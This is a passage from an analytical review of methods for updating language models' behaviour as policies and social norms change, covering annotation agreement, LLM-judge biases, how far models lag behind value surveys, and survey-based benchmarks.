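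The instructions given to annotators determine what these percentages mean. An annotator who dislikes confrontational chatbots should still choose the confrontational response if the policy calls for it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply the one belief set out in the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views, so the dataset works like a survey. Only descriptive annotation can provide evidence about public opinion, and only if the annotators resemble the public.

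The researchers report high agreement among the annotators as evidence of reliability. They measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which *Rating Roulette* (2025) describes as a measure of how consistently several annotators code the same items. The formula is

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The preprint reports values from 0.75 to 0.82, and the conference version from 0.76 to 0.80. At 0.80, the annotators disagreed a fifth as often as they would have by chance.

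This shows that the annotators read the policy in much the same way, which matters because the win rates would mean little if each annotator had applied a different rule. But alpha doesn't show who the annotators were or whether they approved of the policy. Ten people could agree perfectly on which of two reviews of an essay is more confrontational, even if all ten wished that chatbots were kinder.

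A representative survey might even produce a very low alpha. Suppose a country splits 60 to 40 on every question in a test, always with the same side in the majority. If researchers asked a perfect sample for its own views, people would disagree as often as chance predicts, so alpha would be about zero even though the survey had measured public opinion exactly. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) criticizes annotation for alignment on similar grounds, arguing that it aims for consensus and erases the subjectivity it depends on. Disagreement is mostly error when annotators are applying a written policy, but it is part of the result when researchers are measuring what people think.

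A caption on the project page also describes the win rate incorrectly. It states that TRACE "closes 81.8% of the gap" between unlearning and full re-annotation, but 81.8% is how often annotators preferred TRACE to U2A, which doesn't measure how much better the chosen responses were. If U2A scored 50 out of 100 for compliance on every prompt, TRACE 51 and full re-annotation 100, TRACE would beat U2A every time while closing 2% of the gap.

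The share of the gap that TRACE closed can instead be calculated from the policy agreement scores. It is about 34% with the preprint's ceiling of 100%, and 80% with the conference version's ceiling of 73.8%. The caption's figure is therefore close to a defensible one, but by coincidence.

A more basic problem is that the preprint gives conflicting accounts of which model the researchers corrected and toward which policy. In its method section, they start with a model trained under the old policy and move it to the new one. But according to its section on human evaluation, they applied TRACE and U2A to the model trained under the *new* policy, to recover the old policy. The same section then states that annotators chose the response that best followed the new policy.

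If that description were right, the result would mean almost the opposite. A model returned to the old policy should lose when judged on how well it follows the new one, so an 81.8% win rate for TRACE could mean that TRACE had changed the model less than U2A did. But the conference slides and the released code both describe a correction from old to new, and the project page reports the same 81.8%. The preprint's description is therefore probably a mistake or left over from an earlier design. Running the correction from new to old would have been a useful control.

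### Random errors and different values

GPT-4o will sometimes misjudge whether a response complies. To see how much this matters, the researchers deliberately flipped some of its sorting labels before training:

| Labels flipped | U2A | TRACE | DPO-Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 55.3% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| 20% | 54.7% | 61.5% | 62.4% |

TRACE lost 8.7 points when a fifth of the labels were flipped, but it still did better than U2A did with no labels flipped. This is good evidence that occasional mistakes by the judge don't ruin the method. The slides also list Robust-DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy labels, as a comparison for when the judge is imperfect.

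Randomly flipped labels are a poor model of a judge with different values, however, because random errors occur on every subject and have no common direction. Suppose 400 of 20,000 training pairs concern abortion. Flipping a fifth of all the labels at random would corrupt about 80 of those 400 and leave the other 320 correct. Now suppose GPT-4o makes no random errors but mislabels all 400 because it consistently interprets the policy in favor of one side on abortion. The overall error rate would be only 2%, far below the mildest noise in the experiment, but every pair on abortion would train the model toward the wrong behavior.

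The impact weights may help with random errors but not with systematic ones. A randomly flipped pair will often conflict with the reference batch, and TRACE then sets its weight to zero. But the reference batch comes from the same sorting, so if GPT-4o mislabels every pair on a subject, the mislabelled pairs in the batch support the others and the weights do not reduce the error.

Policy agreement might not fall either. If GPT-4o scores the final responses with the same slant, it will count the slanted ones as compliant. A systematic difference between GPT-4o and the public could therefore leave the score at 70.2% or even raise it. Finding that difference would require comparing GPT-4o's labels with independent human labels for each subject.

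### When compliance is the right measure

A defender of TRACE could reply that it was never meant to measure public opinion. Developers are entitled to set policies for their own products, and the right test is then whether the model complies. This reply is strong and covers most of what the experiments did.

Developers have to decide many questions on which the public has no settled view, such as when a chatbot should add a disclaimer or how blunt its feedback should be. One reason to want a single rule in content moderation is that it treats users alike. Two people who post the same sentence should presumably get the same result. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) likewise recommends prescriptive guidelines for datasets meant for a moderation system. Averaging the annotators' personal opinions would only make the rule less clear in such a dataset.

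Written policies are also easier to criticize than many other sources of ground truth. The TRACE preprint includes its policies in full, so anyone can see that financial crime is in the lowest tier and can object to that. The cost model that scored LANCET also reflects choices about what counts as harm, but nobody can identify those choices from its parameters.

The defense is strongest when it is clear whose policy it is. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, asks who decided that the chosen objectives were appropriate, for example the development team, the company or an independent body. In the TRACE experiments, the research team decided, which is fine for an experiment. A company that used the method could make this equally clear by putting its name on the policy. Since it would not be claiming to report the public's views, it would not be replacing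 them with its own.

TRACE's technical assumptions also fit this use. According to the preprint, the method needs a formal statement of the old policy, which developers have when they change their own rules but not when they inherit a model with undocumented principles. A company may well have such a statement, but a society has no official text of its old norms to compare with the new ones.

But *The Realignment Problem* also presents TRACE as an answer to "cultural shifts", and the slides list shifting cultural norms alongside new regulations, changes in institutional risk tolerance and rewritten annotation guidelines. Chen and colleagues similarly give both regulations and cultural norms as reasons to correct a model, though they add that the notion of desirable behavior is "sometimes contested".

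These kinds of change need different evidence. A company's tolerance for risk changes when the company decides to change it, so its official policy is authoritative. A regulation is set outside the company, but lawyers can compare the policy with the text of the law. A cultural norm depends on what people expect of one another, so a policy meant to express it may be factually wrong about what they expect.

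Updating a model to a new cultural norm involves finding out what the norm is, writing a policy that expresses it, and training the model to follow the policy. TRACE automates the training, and its evaluation covers only that step.

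## Can a language model judge say what people think now?

An LLM judge can quickly and inexpensively estimate what a new norm is, but its estimate may reflect the model's biases or outdated public opinion. The method is appealing because language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and researchers already use them at almost every stage of behavior correction.

### One judge in three jobs

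An LLM judge can label the training data, write corrected answers for the model to imitate, and score the finished model. In the TRACE preprint, GPT-4o did all three, so its mistakes could enter the training data and then count as correct in the test.

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions about norms, and the judge's answer differs from the public's on 20 of them. Model A, which learned from the judge's labels, gives the judge's answer on 90% of the questions where the judge and the public agree and 90% of those where they differ, so the judge scores it at 90. But A agrees with the public on only 74 questions: 72 of the 80 where the judge and the public agree, and 2 of the other 20. Model B gives the public's answer every time, and the judge scores it at 80. A study that relied on this judge would conclude that A was the better update.

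The score is only partly circular, because training can fail. A model may fail to learn the judge's standard or to apply it to new prompts, and TRACE's compliance rate of about 70% suggests that this happens often. A high score is evidence that the model follows the judge, but not that the judge was right about the 20 disputed questions.

### Judges and their students

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested in *Preference Leakage* whether judges overrate models trained on the judges' own output. Three large models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The large models then compared these "students" in pairs on two public sets of test questions and judged which had answered better.

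Let $W_{ij}$ be the share of contests that judge $j$ awards to the student of model $i$. For two large models $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_j}{A_j}\right),\qquad A_i=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

with $A_j$ defined in the same way. For example, GPT-4o might award its own student 60% of the contests against Gemini's student, while Gemini awards GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, so the first fraction is 0.2. If there are no ties, the second fraction is also 0.2, and the score is 20%.

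| Large models compared | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the two students are evenly matched on average, a score of 23.6% means that each student got about 62% of the wins from its own judge and about 38% from the other. The choice of judge alone could then reverse a study's result. The scores near zero for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favored its own student, or that the two judges had the same preferences, in which case swapping them would not reveal any bias.

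Li and colleagues found less bias when the judge was only related to the model that wrote the training data, such as another version from the same family. They also found less when they mixed other text into that data. The bias was especially strong on subjective questions. The judges also had trouble recognizing their student models' answers, so telling them to be fair would probably not help much.

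The researchers attribute the bias to features such as style, format and wording, and their test questions were not about norms. A student could presumably pick up its judge's opinion about remote work as easily as its way of formatting lists, but the experiment did not test this.

### Adding more judges

An obvious remedy is a panel of judges from different companies, whose biases might cancel out. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on items that 100 people had each labelled. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a judge made an error when it differed from the majority of the 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

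$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Difficult items explained only a small part of this gap. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together.

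*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten openly available judges, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

Neither result comes from a test of norms. But if several models share a view of remote work because they learned from the same websites, a panel of them will agree whether or not the public does. If a study confirmed GPT-4o's verdicts with models from three other companies, their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence than it appeared.

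### Questions on which people disagree

Judges have a further problem when the public is divided. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected questions that people tend to disagree on, including 200 about social and cultural norms, such as whether biting your nails in public is rude. Five models first answered the questions and were allowed to stay neutral. Each model then judged two short answers that took opposite sides, and could declare a tie.

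On the norm questions, GPT-4o was neutral 71 percentage points less often when judging than when answering. The other four models dropped by 52 to 68 points. When the models scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, GPT-4o's drop shrank to 38 points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was more neutral when judging than when answering. A model's balanced answers are therefore poor evidence that it will judge evenly, and its neutrality as a judge depends heavily on the judging format.

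A judge's choice of one answer over another may reflect how well the answer is argued rather than the position it takes. Radharapu and colleagues found that reasoning and presentation influenced the judges' choices. They also concede that neutrality isn't always desirable, for example when local law settles a question on which countries differ. They had no data on how people split on the norm questions, so they could not check whose views the judges had decided against.

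One-sided verdicts matter in behavior correction because they become training labels. If a population splits 60 to 40 on a question and the judge always picks the majority's answer, every preference pair will favor that answer and the data will omit the minority's view. If the judge always picks the minority's answer, training will move the model away from what most people think.

Researchers could instead ask a model for percentages. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini to predict the results of a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults. The model either answered 20 times as a member of a demographic group or estimated the group's whole distribution of answers at once. Across 84 policy questions and 20 groups, the direct estimate was closer to the survey in 77.3%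 of cases. The simulated respondents agreed with one another far too much. The survey came out seven months before the model's training data ended, so the model may have learned some of the results. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can describe disagreement that doesn't show up when it answers as one person at a time.

### How old is a model's picture of public values?

Even an estimate that preserves disagreement may describe what people used to think. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models with the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. The paper used answers collected between about 1999 and 2023 (waves 4 to 7) from 40 countries that took part in at least three of those waves.

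The researchers chose ten survey items on topics such as the importance of God, whether abortion or homosexuality can be justified, and whether most people can be trusted. They asked each model to estimate how a population would answer, and averaged ten estimates for each item. Some prompts named no country, some named only a country, and others also named the year of a survey. The researchers then used the answers to place each country on a map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance and political participation.

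When a prompt named only the country, the models placed it fairly well. Their answers were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from the latest surveyed position, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 when the prompt named no country. For scale, the average country is 0.40 units from the center of the map. The average error ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors.

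Daryani and colleagues dated each answer by finding the survey wave closest to it and counting the years between that wave and the country's latest one. They left out four countries that had barely changed.

| Model | Average lag | Countries where the latest wave was closest | Change captured on clear trends | Timing signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.5 years | 56% | 56% | 0.123 |
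| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.7 years | 58% | 68% | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.0 years | 42% | 58% | 0.049 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.0 years | 36% | 45% | 0.085 |

Part of the lag may come from random errors rather than from knowledge that stops several years before the latest survey. No answer can be closest to a survey later than the latest one, so random errors can only push the average back. Picking one of each country's waves at random would hit the latest wave 30% of the time and land about 1.2 waves back on average. Claude averaged 0.97 waves back and Gemini 0.67. Either cause is a problem for a researcher who needs to know which of two norms is current.

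Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries too far toward self-expression, the direction in which most of those countries had been moving, so the models were not simply more conservative than the public. The study measures the lag from the latest survey, which for the United States took place in 2017, so it cannot show how accurately the models estimate American opinion since then.

Naming the year of the latest survey barely helped. The average improvement ranged from −0.005 units for Claude, a slight worsening, to 0.009 for GPT. A small effect would be expected if the models were already estimating recent opinion. But if they contained better information and a date was enough to elicit it, naming the year should have reduced the lag. The models may still contain such information in a form that this simple prompt does not bring out.

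### Change, timing and reversals

By naming different years, the researchers could compare each model's account of change with the surveys. Ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, had moved clearly in one direction, and the models captured a median of 45% to 68% of that movement. The models slightly overstated movement in the four countries that had barely changed, although four countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

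Nearly all the countries moved toward secular and self-expression values, so a model can get the direction right without any information about a particular country. Daryani and colleagues therefore tested whether the models had the timing right. They measured the cosine of the angle between each step in a model's account and the country's real step over the same years. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They then shuffled the model's steps across periods and compared again.

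If a country first becomes more secular and later more tolerant, a model that predicts the changes in that order has an average cosine of 1. Swapping its two steps lowers the average to 0. A model that predicts equal movement toward both values in each period has an average cosine of 0.71 in either order. This second model has learned the general trend but not when each change happened.

The timing signal in the table is the average cosine with the dates in the right order minus the average after shuffling them. Gemini's cosine was 0.404 in the right order and 0.281 after shuffling, so about 70% of its apparent agreement didn't depend on the order of the dates. Claude's signal was only just distinguishable from zero, and GPT's and Qwen's were not. Qwen captured the most change on clear trends, but there was no clear evidence that its estimates tracked when the change happened.

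The shuffling test has little power for countries with three surveys, because they have only two steps to swap. The signals were larger among the 14 countries with four surveys, and only Qwen's was indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers instead dropped nine countries with missing survey items, only Gemini's signal remained clear.

Reversals were even harder for the models to reproduce. In India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, values moved one way and then turned sharply back. Four models were tested on these six countries, and they made a sharp turn at the right survey in seven of the 24 cases. They also covered at least half the real distance in only four of those seven: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia, and Gemini for Jordan. For Zimbabwe, Claude turned at the right time but covered just 19% of the distance.

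For behavior correction, missing a reversal in public opinion is probably worse than a short lag. If the judge extended the old trend, the correction would look like progress but would push the model toward a view the public had begun to abandon.

These findings concern broad national values measured by ten items. A model could inaccurately describe how Thailand's religious values have changed and still correctly report that working from home has become ordinary there.

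### Why an earlier study found the models up to date

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared models' answers to 75 questions with responses from waves 5, 6 and 7 of the same survey. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, were closest to the latest wave.

The two studies agree on averages. When Daryani and colleagues averaged the distances over all the countries, the latest wave fit best for every model. The lag appeared only when they looked at each country separately, because good matches in some countries had hidden poor ones in others. Even on average, Claude was only slightly closer to the latest wave (0.180 units) than to the one before (0.184).

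Liu and colleagues also averaged over far fewer countries. They kept only those whose opinions the model matched about as well as the worldwide average did, which left six for GPT-5 and seven for DeepSeek-R1. They chose these countries using the latest wave, so the comparison probably favored that wave. The models matched most of the 66 countries and regions in the latest wave less well than the worldwide average did, and Egypt and Myanmar were among the poorest matches.

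Liu and colleagues' prompts for this test named no country and asked the model to estimate how "humans" might respond. If a model always gives the same fairly secular and tolerant answer, and Japan and the Netherlands have been moving toward that answer, their latest survey will be the closest match even if the model has no information about dates. Liu and colleagues suggest that recent human feedback and more recent online text explain the match. This is plausible, but their test cannot distinguish these causes from a fixed answer that the countries happened to approach.

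Both results can therefore be true, because a model's general outlook may resemble recent opinion in a handful of countries while its description of opinion in a particular country is often closer to an older survey. Someone correcting a model for users in Thailand needs the description of Thai opinion, not the general outlook.

Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 matched Chinese opinion more closely when they asked the questions in Chinese without naming the country. Its score rose from 0.815 to 0.853 on their scale from 0 to 1. The same judge may therefore apply a different picture of public opinion depending on whether its instructions are in English or Chinese.

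### Comparing estimates with election polls

Values change slowly, so opinion that shifts within months is a harder test. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used predictions that models had made daily during the 2024 US presidential election. The models predicted what share of voters would view each candidate favorably, and the paper compared their answers with five polls conducted between July and October.

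All nine model configurations in the comparison overestimated Kamala Harris's favorability. The median estimate was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was well above 80%. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller, with estimates above some polls and below others. Internet access did not consistently improve the estimates, and GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout the period.

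Parikh and colleagues caution against treating this as the models' own political preference, since the prompts asked about voters. One possible explanation they give is that the models had less to learn from about Harris, who became the candidate only months before the election, than about Trump, who had been prominent for a decade. If that is right, models may also have too little to learn from when a norm has only recently changed. But the models date from 2024, and favorability in a campaign is much more volatile than most norms.

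### How far does this carry over to judging?

In the studies by Gong, Daryani, Liu, Parikh and their colleagues, models estimated other people's opinions and did not judge responses, so a lag of 4.5 to 7.0 years does not measure how out of date an LLM judge's verdicts are.

A judge may do worse than the estimates suggest, because prompts for judges usually ask which response is better or whether a response complies with a rule, and a model that can describe public opinion accurately may not use that information unless the prompt asks for it. It may also do better, because its judgments can match public opinion even if it can't describe that opinion accurately, or because researchers have put recent survey results in its prompt. The estimates still show that a capable model doesn't necessarily have accurate information about current opinion.

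There is still a strong case for using language models as judges. They cost far less than people and can apply one standard to thousands of answers. Their output can also be stable. When Liu and colleagues reordered answer options or changed the examples in a prompt, the pattern of matches across countries stayed nearly the same, with correlations of at least 0.966. Judges also often agree with people, and Radharapu and colleagues cite a study in which agreement with human evaluators reached 80%, mainly where people had a clear preference or a majority vote could represent them.

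A model agrees with people less often when a test includes more items on which people disagree with each other. Kohli drew equal numbers of items with low, medium and high disagreement, and GPT-4o differed from the majority of annotators on 35.4% of them. That was a language task, so the rate for norms could be higher or lower. As with TRACE's sorting labels, an overall rate does not show whether the errors are scattered or concentrated on one subject.

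Measuring a judge's agreement with a fixed set of labels also cannot show that the labels are out of date. A judge that matched 80% of annotators' choices in 2023 will still match about 80% of those choices in 2026, however much public opinion has changed. Judges are attractive because they are consistent, but that consistency hides the changes in opinion that a correction is supposed to follow.

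Some evaluations avoid this problem by giving the judge a narrower task. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) used pairs of prompts about public controversies, for example asking a model to explain why sweatshops harm workers and then why sweatshops benefit workers. The judge scored only whether the two answers expressed the same underlying view. On answers written to be consistent, people gave an average score of 99 out of 100 and the judge gave 82. On answers written to contradict each other, people gave 3 and the judge gave 8. The judge could do this task fairly well without knowing what the public thinks. But because the score measures only consistency, a model that always advised doctors to conceal a cancer diagnosis, as most American physicians did in 1961, could score very well.

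## What do opinion surveys add, and what do they miss?

Opinion surveys record what people in a defined population answered on known dates. A study that uses a survey as ground truth can compare a model directly with the public, whereas an LLM judge only estimates what the public thinks. To make the comparison, researchers have to turn thousands of individual answers into one target and choose how to measure a model's distance from it.

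### From answers to a score

The best surveys begin with a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Some groups still respond less often than others, so survey organizations weight the responses. If people under 30 make up 20% of a country's adults but only 10% of respondents, each response from that group counts double. The ground truth is the answer distribution, which is the weighted share of respondents who chose each answer.

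A language model can also produce a distribution, either through the probabilities it assigns to the answer options or by stating percentages. When the $N$ options have a natural order, researchers often measure how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are with the normalized Wasserstein distance:

$$d(P,Q)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

Here $F_P(k)$ is the share of $P$ that falls on option $k$ or an earlier one. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when everyone in one population chooses the first option and everyone in the other chooses the last.

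*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) reports results from surveys in 1996 and 2018 that asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule was a good or bad way to govern the country. In 1996, 1.0% answered "very good", 5.8% "fairly good", 23.1% "fairly bad" and 70.1% "very bad". In 2018, the corresponding shares were 13.1%, 25.9%, 22.2% and 38.9%.

Suppose we ask a model about 2018 and it gives the 1996 figures. Its running totals over the first three options are 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9, and the correct totals are 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2. The gaps are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, which average 25.2 points, or a distance of 0.252. The table compares this model with three other invented models.

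| Prediction for 2018 | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the 1996 figures | 1.0% | 5.8% | 23.1% | 70.1% | 0.252 |
| B: everyone gives the top answer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.378 |
| C: a near miss | 15% | 33% | 20% | 32% | 0.059 |
| D: equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.122 |

Models A and B get the most common answer right but are the furthest from the survey, while C is the closest even though it gets that answer wrong. D uses no information about Bangladesh and is still closer than A and B, so a distance means little without the distance of an uninformed guess for comparison.

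Saha and colleagues paired older and newer survey answers to the same question in the same country, which gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries. In 68.2% of the pairs where opinion had shifted, the most common answer stayed the same. A test with one correct answer per question would miss most of those shifts.

It would certainly miss the change in Bangladesh, where the share calling army rule good rose from 6.8% to 39.0%. Many researchers would find that change unwelcome, so the question helps distinguish tracking public opinion from substituting researchers' own views. A model that tracked Bangladeshi opinion would have had to move toward supporters of army rule.

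### The first survey benchmarks and their successors

The method goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared nine models with the American public. The study took 1,498 questions from polls by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center and compared each model's answer distribution with the weighted distributions for the whole sample and for 60 demographic groups. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any model was.

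One OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, like model B in the table. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. Santurkar and colleagues note that checking only its top answers would have made it look highly representative of Democrats, even though it did not reflect the disagreement among them.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using 2,556 questions from Pew's global polls and the World Values Survey. The one model they tested, from Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When they asked it to answer as a Russian would, it gave a 73.9% probability to the view that sex between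 unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, compared with about 31% of Russians who had said so. They computed each country's distribution from unweighted counts of respondents, and their measure ignored the order of the answer options.

Both papers study whose opinions a model resembles, not whether an update worked. Santurkar and colleagues also warned that their dataset was meant as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized", because matching the public can mean copying its prejudices.

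Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) later did train on such data, in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, but only to predict how a named group would answer. They trained models on 3,229 Pew questions and tested them on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. Training reduced the distance between Llama 3 70B's predictions and the real answers to 0.096, from 0.160 with the best prompt. Predicting equal shares for every option would have scored 0.208. A random resample of the respondents scored 0.033 against the original sample, which is about as close as a prediction can be expected to get. Training therefore closed about half of the gap between the prompted model and that floor.

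This is good evidence that survey training carries over to new questions and another pollster. But the models learned to describe groups on request, given a question and a group but no date. A model could become much better at reporting what Southerners think without changing the advice it gives to anyone.

Saha and colleagues added dates to the comparison by asking six models to predict each country's survey answers in an older and a newer year. They kept only the questions on which a model had shown some knowledge of the country. Where opinion had shifted, each prediction was closest to the survey from its own year in only 9% to 15% of pairs. In 80% to 87% of pairs, both predictions were closer to the same year's survey, so the models had mostly described the same opinions for both years. This agrees with the time lag that Daryani and colleagues found using broader measures of national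 values.

### Is the drift in "Right Now, Wrong Then" real?

A method for updating values could use such dates directly. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to preferences that change over time, which they call non-stationary preferences. Each preference pair carries a time step $t_i$, and older pairs count for less:

$$L=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\left(\tau\Delta_i\right)$$

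$T$ is the present, and $\Delta_i$ and $\tau$ have the same roles as $\Delta$ and $\beta$ in TRACE, respectively. The discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Several of the experiments use $\gamma=0.95$, which gives a pair from 50 steps before the newest one about 8% of the newest pair's weight.

The method is appealing for behavior correction because nobody has to list bad answers, as LANCET requires, or write a policy, as TRACE does. Instead, the most recent data determine the direction of the correction. If the dates and preferences came from the public, the method would track public opinion almost by construction.

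In these experiments, Son and colleagues did not test language models on a real population's change of opinion. For one dataset, they took Durmus and colleagues' survey questions and spread them over 100 invented time steps. The preferences began as those of the United States and blended steadily into those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. In two other datasets, the change was a switch between reward models, in one case from a model's helpfulness score to its safety score. The training examples got their time steps at random.

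On the country data, the method ranked more than 60% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO and 50% for random guessing. That is a real improvement. An artificial drift is a sensible way to test for it, because the researchers knew exactly what had changed and when, and the answers before and after the drift came from real people.

But a steady blend of two countries is an easy change to track. It has no reversals, and it supplies data at 100 evenly spaced moments, whereas a survey may have three or four waves. The time labels also determine which answers count as current. If the researchers had run the blend from Germany to the United States, the method would have learned American views and reported them as the latest. The experiments show that the method favors the answers with the newest dates, and someone still has to check that the dates are genuine.

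*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) also uses survey-style data to update values, but it aims to move a model toward whichever value someone picks. Its training data consist of 594 descriptions of ten basic human values, such as tradition, security and self-direction. None of these studies tests whether training moves a model from a population's earlier answers to that population's later answers to the same questions.

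### What surveys miss

The most obvious limit of survey data is their age. Saha and colleagues' benchmark contains nothing after 2022, because the World Values Survey had not released its eighth wave when they wrote in 2026. Testing a correction made now on those data would compare it with opinion at least four years old. National surveys can be much more recent. The 2024 round of the Cooperative Election Study, the American survey that Gong and colleagues used in its 2022 edition, came out in April 2025. But surveys can show change only if pollsters asked the same question at least twice. If nobody asked about remote work before the pandemic, no later survey can show how much opinion changed.

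Answers can also differ between two survey rounds when nobody has really changed their mind. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over several sessions spanning up to two weeks. The 404 participants who completed at least three sessions changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. In a large survey, these changes mostly cancel out because they affect both rounds alike. They are a bigger problem for a method like Son and colleagues', which learns from individual choices and gives the newest ones the most weight.

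Nonresponse is a more serious problem because the errors it causes may not cancel out. Suppose a population splits 60 to 40 in favor of something, and opponents are half as likely as supporters to answer the question. The survey will then find 60 in favor for every 20 against, or 75% support. Weighting by age or region corrects this only if age or region explains who doesn't answer.

Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, tested what happens when researchers fill in skipped answers. They deleted half of the answers to a question, filled them in, and estimated how the answers were related to political ideology. When the deletions were random, the 95% confidence intervals from a standard statistical method contained the true value 95.7% of the time. When certain answers were more likely to be deleted, that fell to 88.4%. The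 best language model setup reached 88.9%, so language models don't remove the problem.

Survey data are also most often missing where a test of changing norms needs them. Daryani and colleagues found that the gaps in the World Values Survey cluster on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies.

Wording affects models' answers as well as people's. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that rephrasing prompts brought one model's simulated answers closer to those of American voters on four of eight questions, including climate change and gay marriage. The same four improved in comparisons with both the 2020 and 2024 election surveys. Rephrasing did not help on gun regulation, income inequality or health insurance. These gains involve no new information about the public, so researchers who change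 both their prompts and their model could mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

The procedure for getting an answer out of the model matters even more. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models. When Mistral 7B explained itself before each answer, it differed from the American averages by 0.022 on a squared-error scale if its answers were sampled at random from its probabilities, and by 0.188 if it always took the most likely next word. Germany and Iran differ by 0.069 on the same scale. Changing a technical setting can therefore move the same model from close to the American averages to further from them than Germany is from Iran.

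The Mistral setup with the best match on average answers got them roughly right, but with combinations of views that real Americans don't have. People's answers are linked, so someone who wants a larger role for religion is also more likely to hold certain views about mothers and work. Libovický measured how far the pattern of these links in each model's answers was from the human pattern. This setup's pattern was 1.62 from the Americans', while the patterns of any two countries compared were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart.

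### From a ticked box to advice

Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose between four options, and Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a match on multiple-choice questions carries over to ordinary conversation. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* is designed to test this, first on unseen survey questions and then on separate benchmarks of behavior. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which compares the values in models' short and long answers, proposes that alignment training should link the two, which suggests that they don't already agree.

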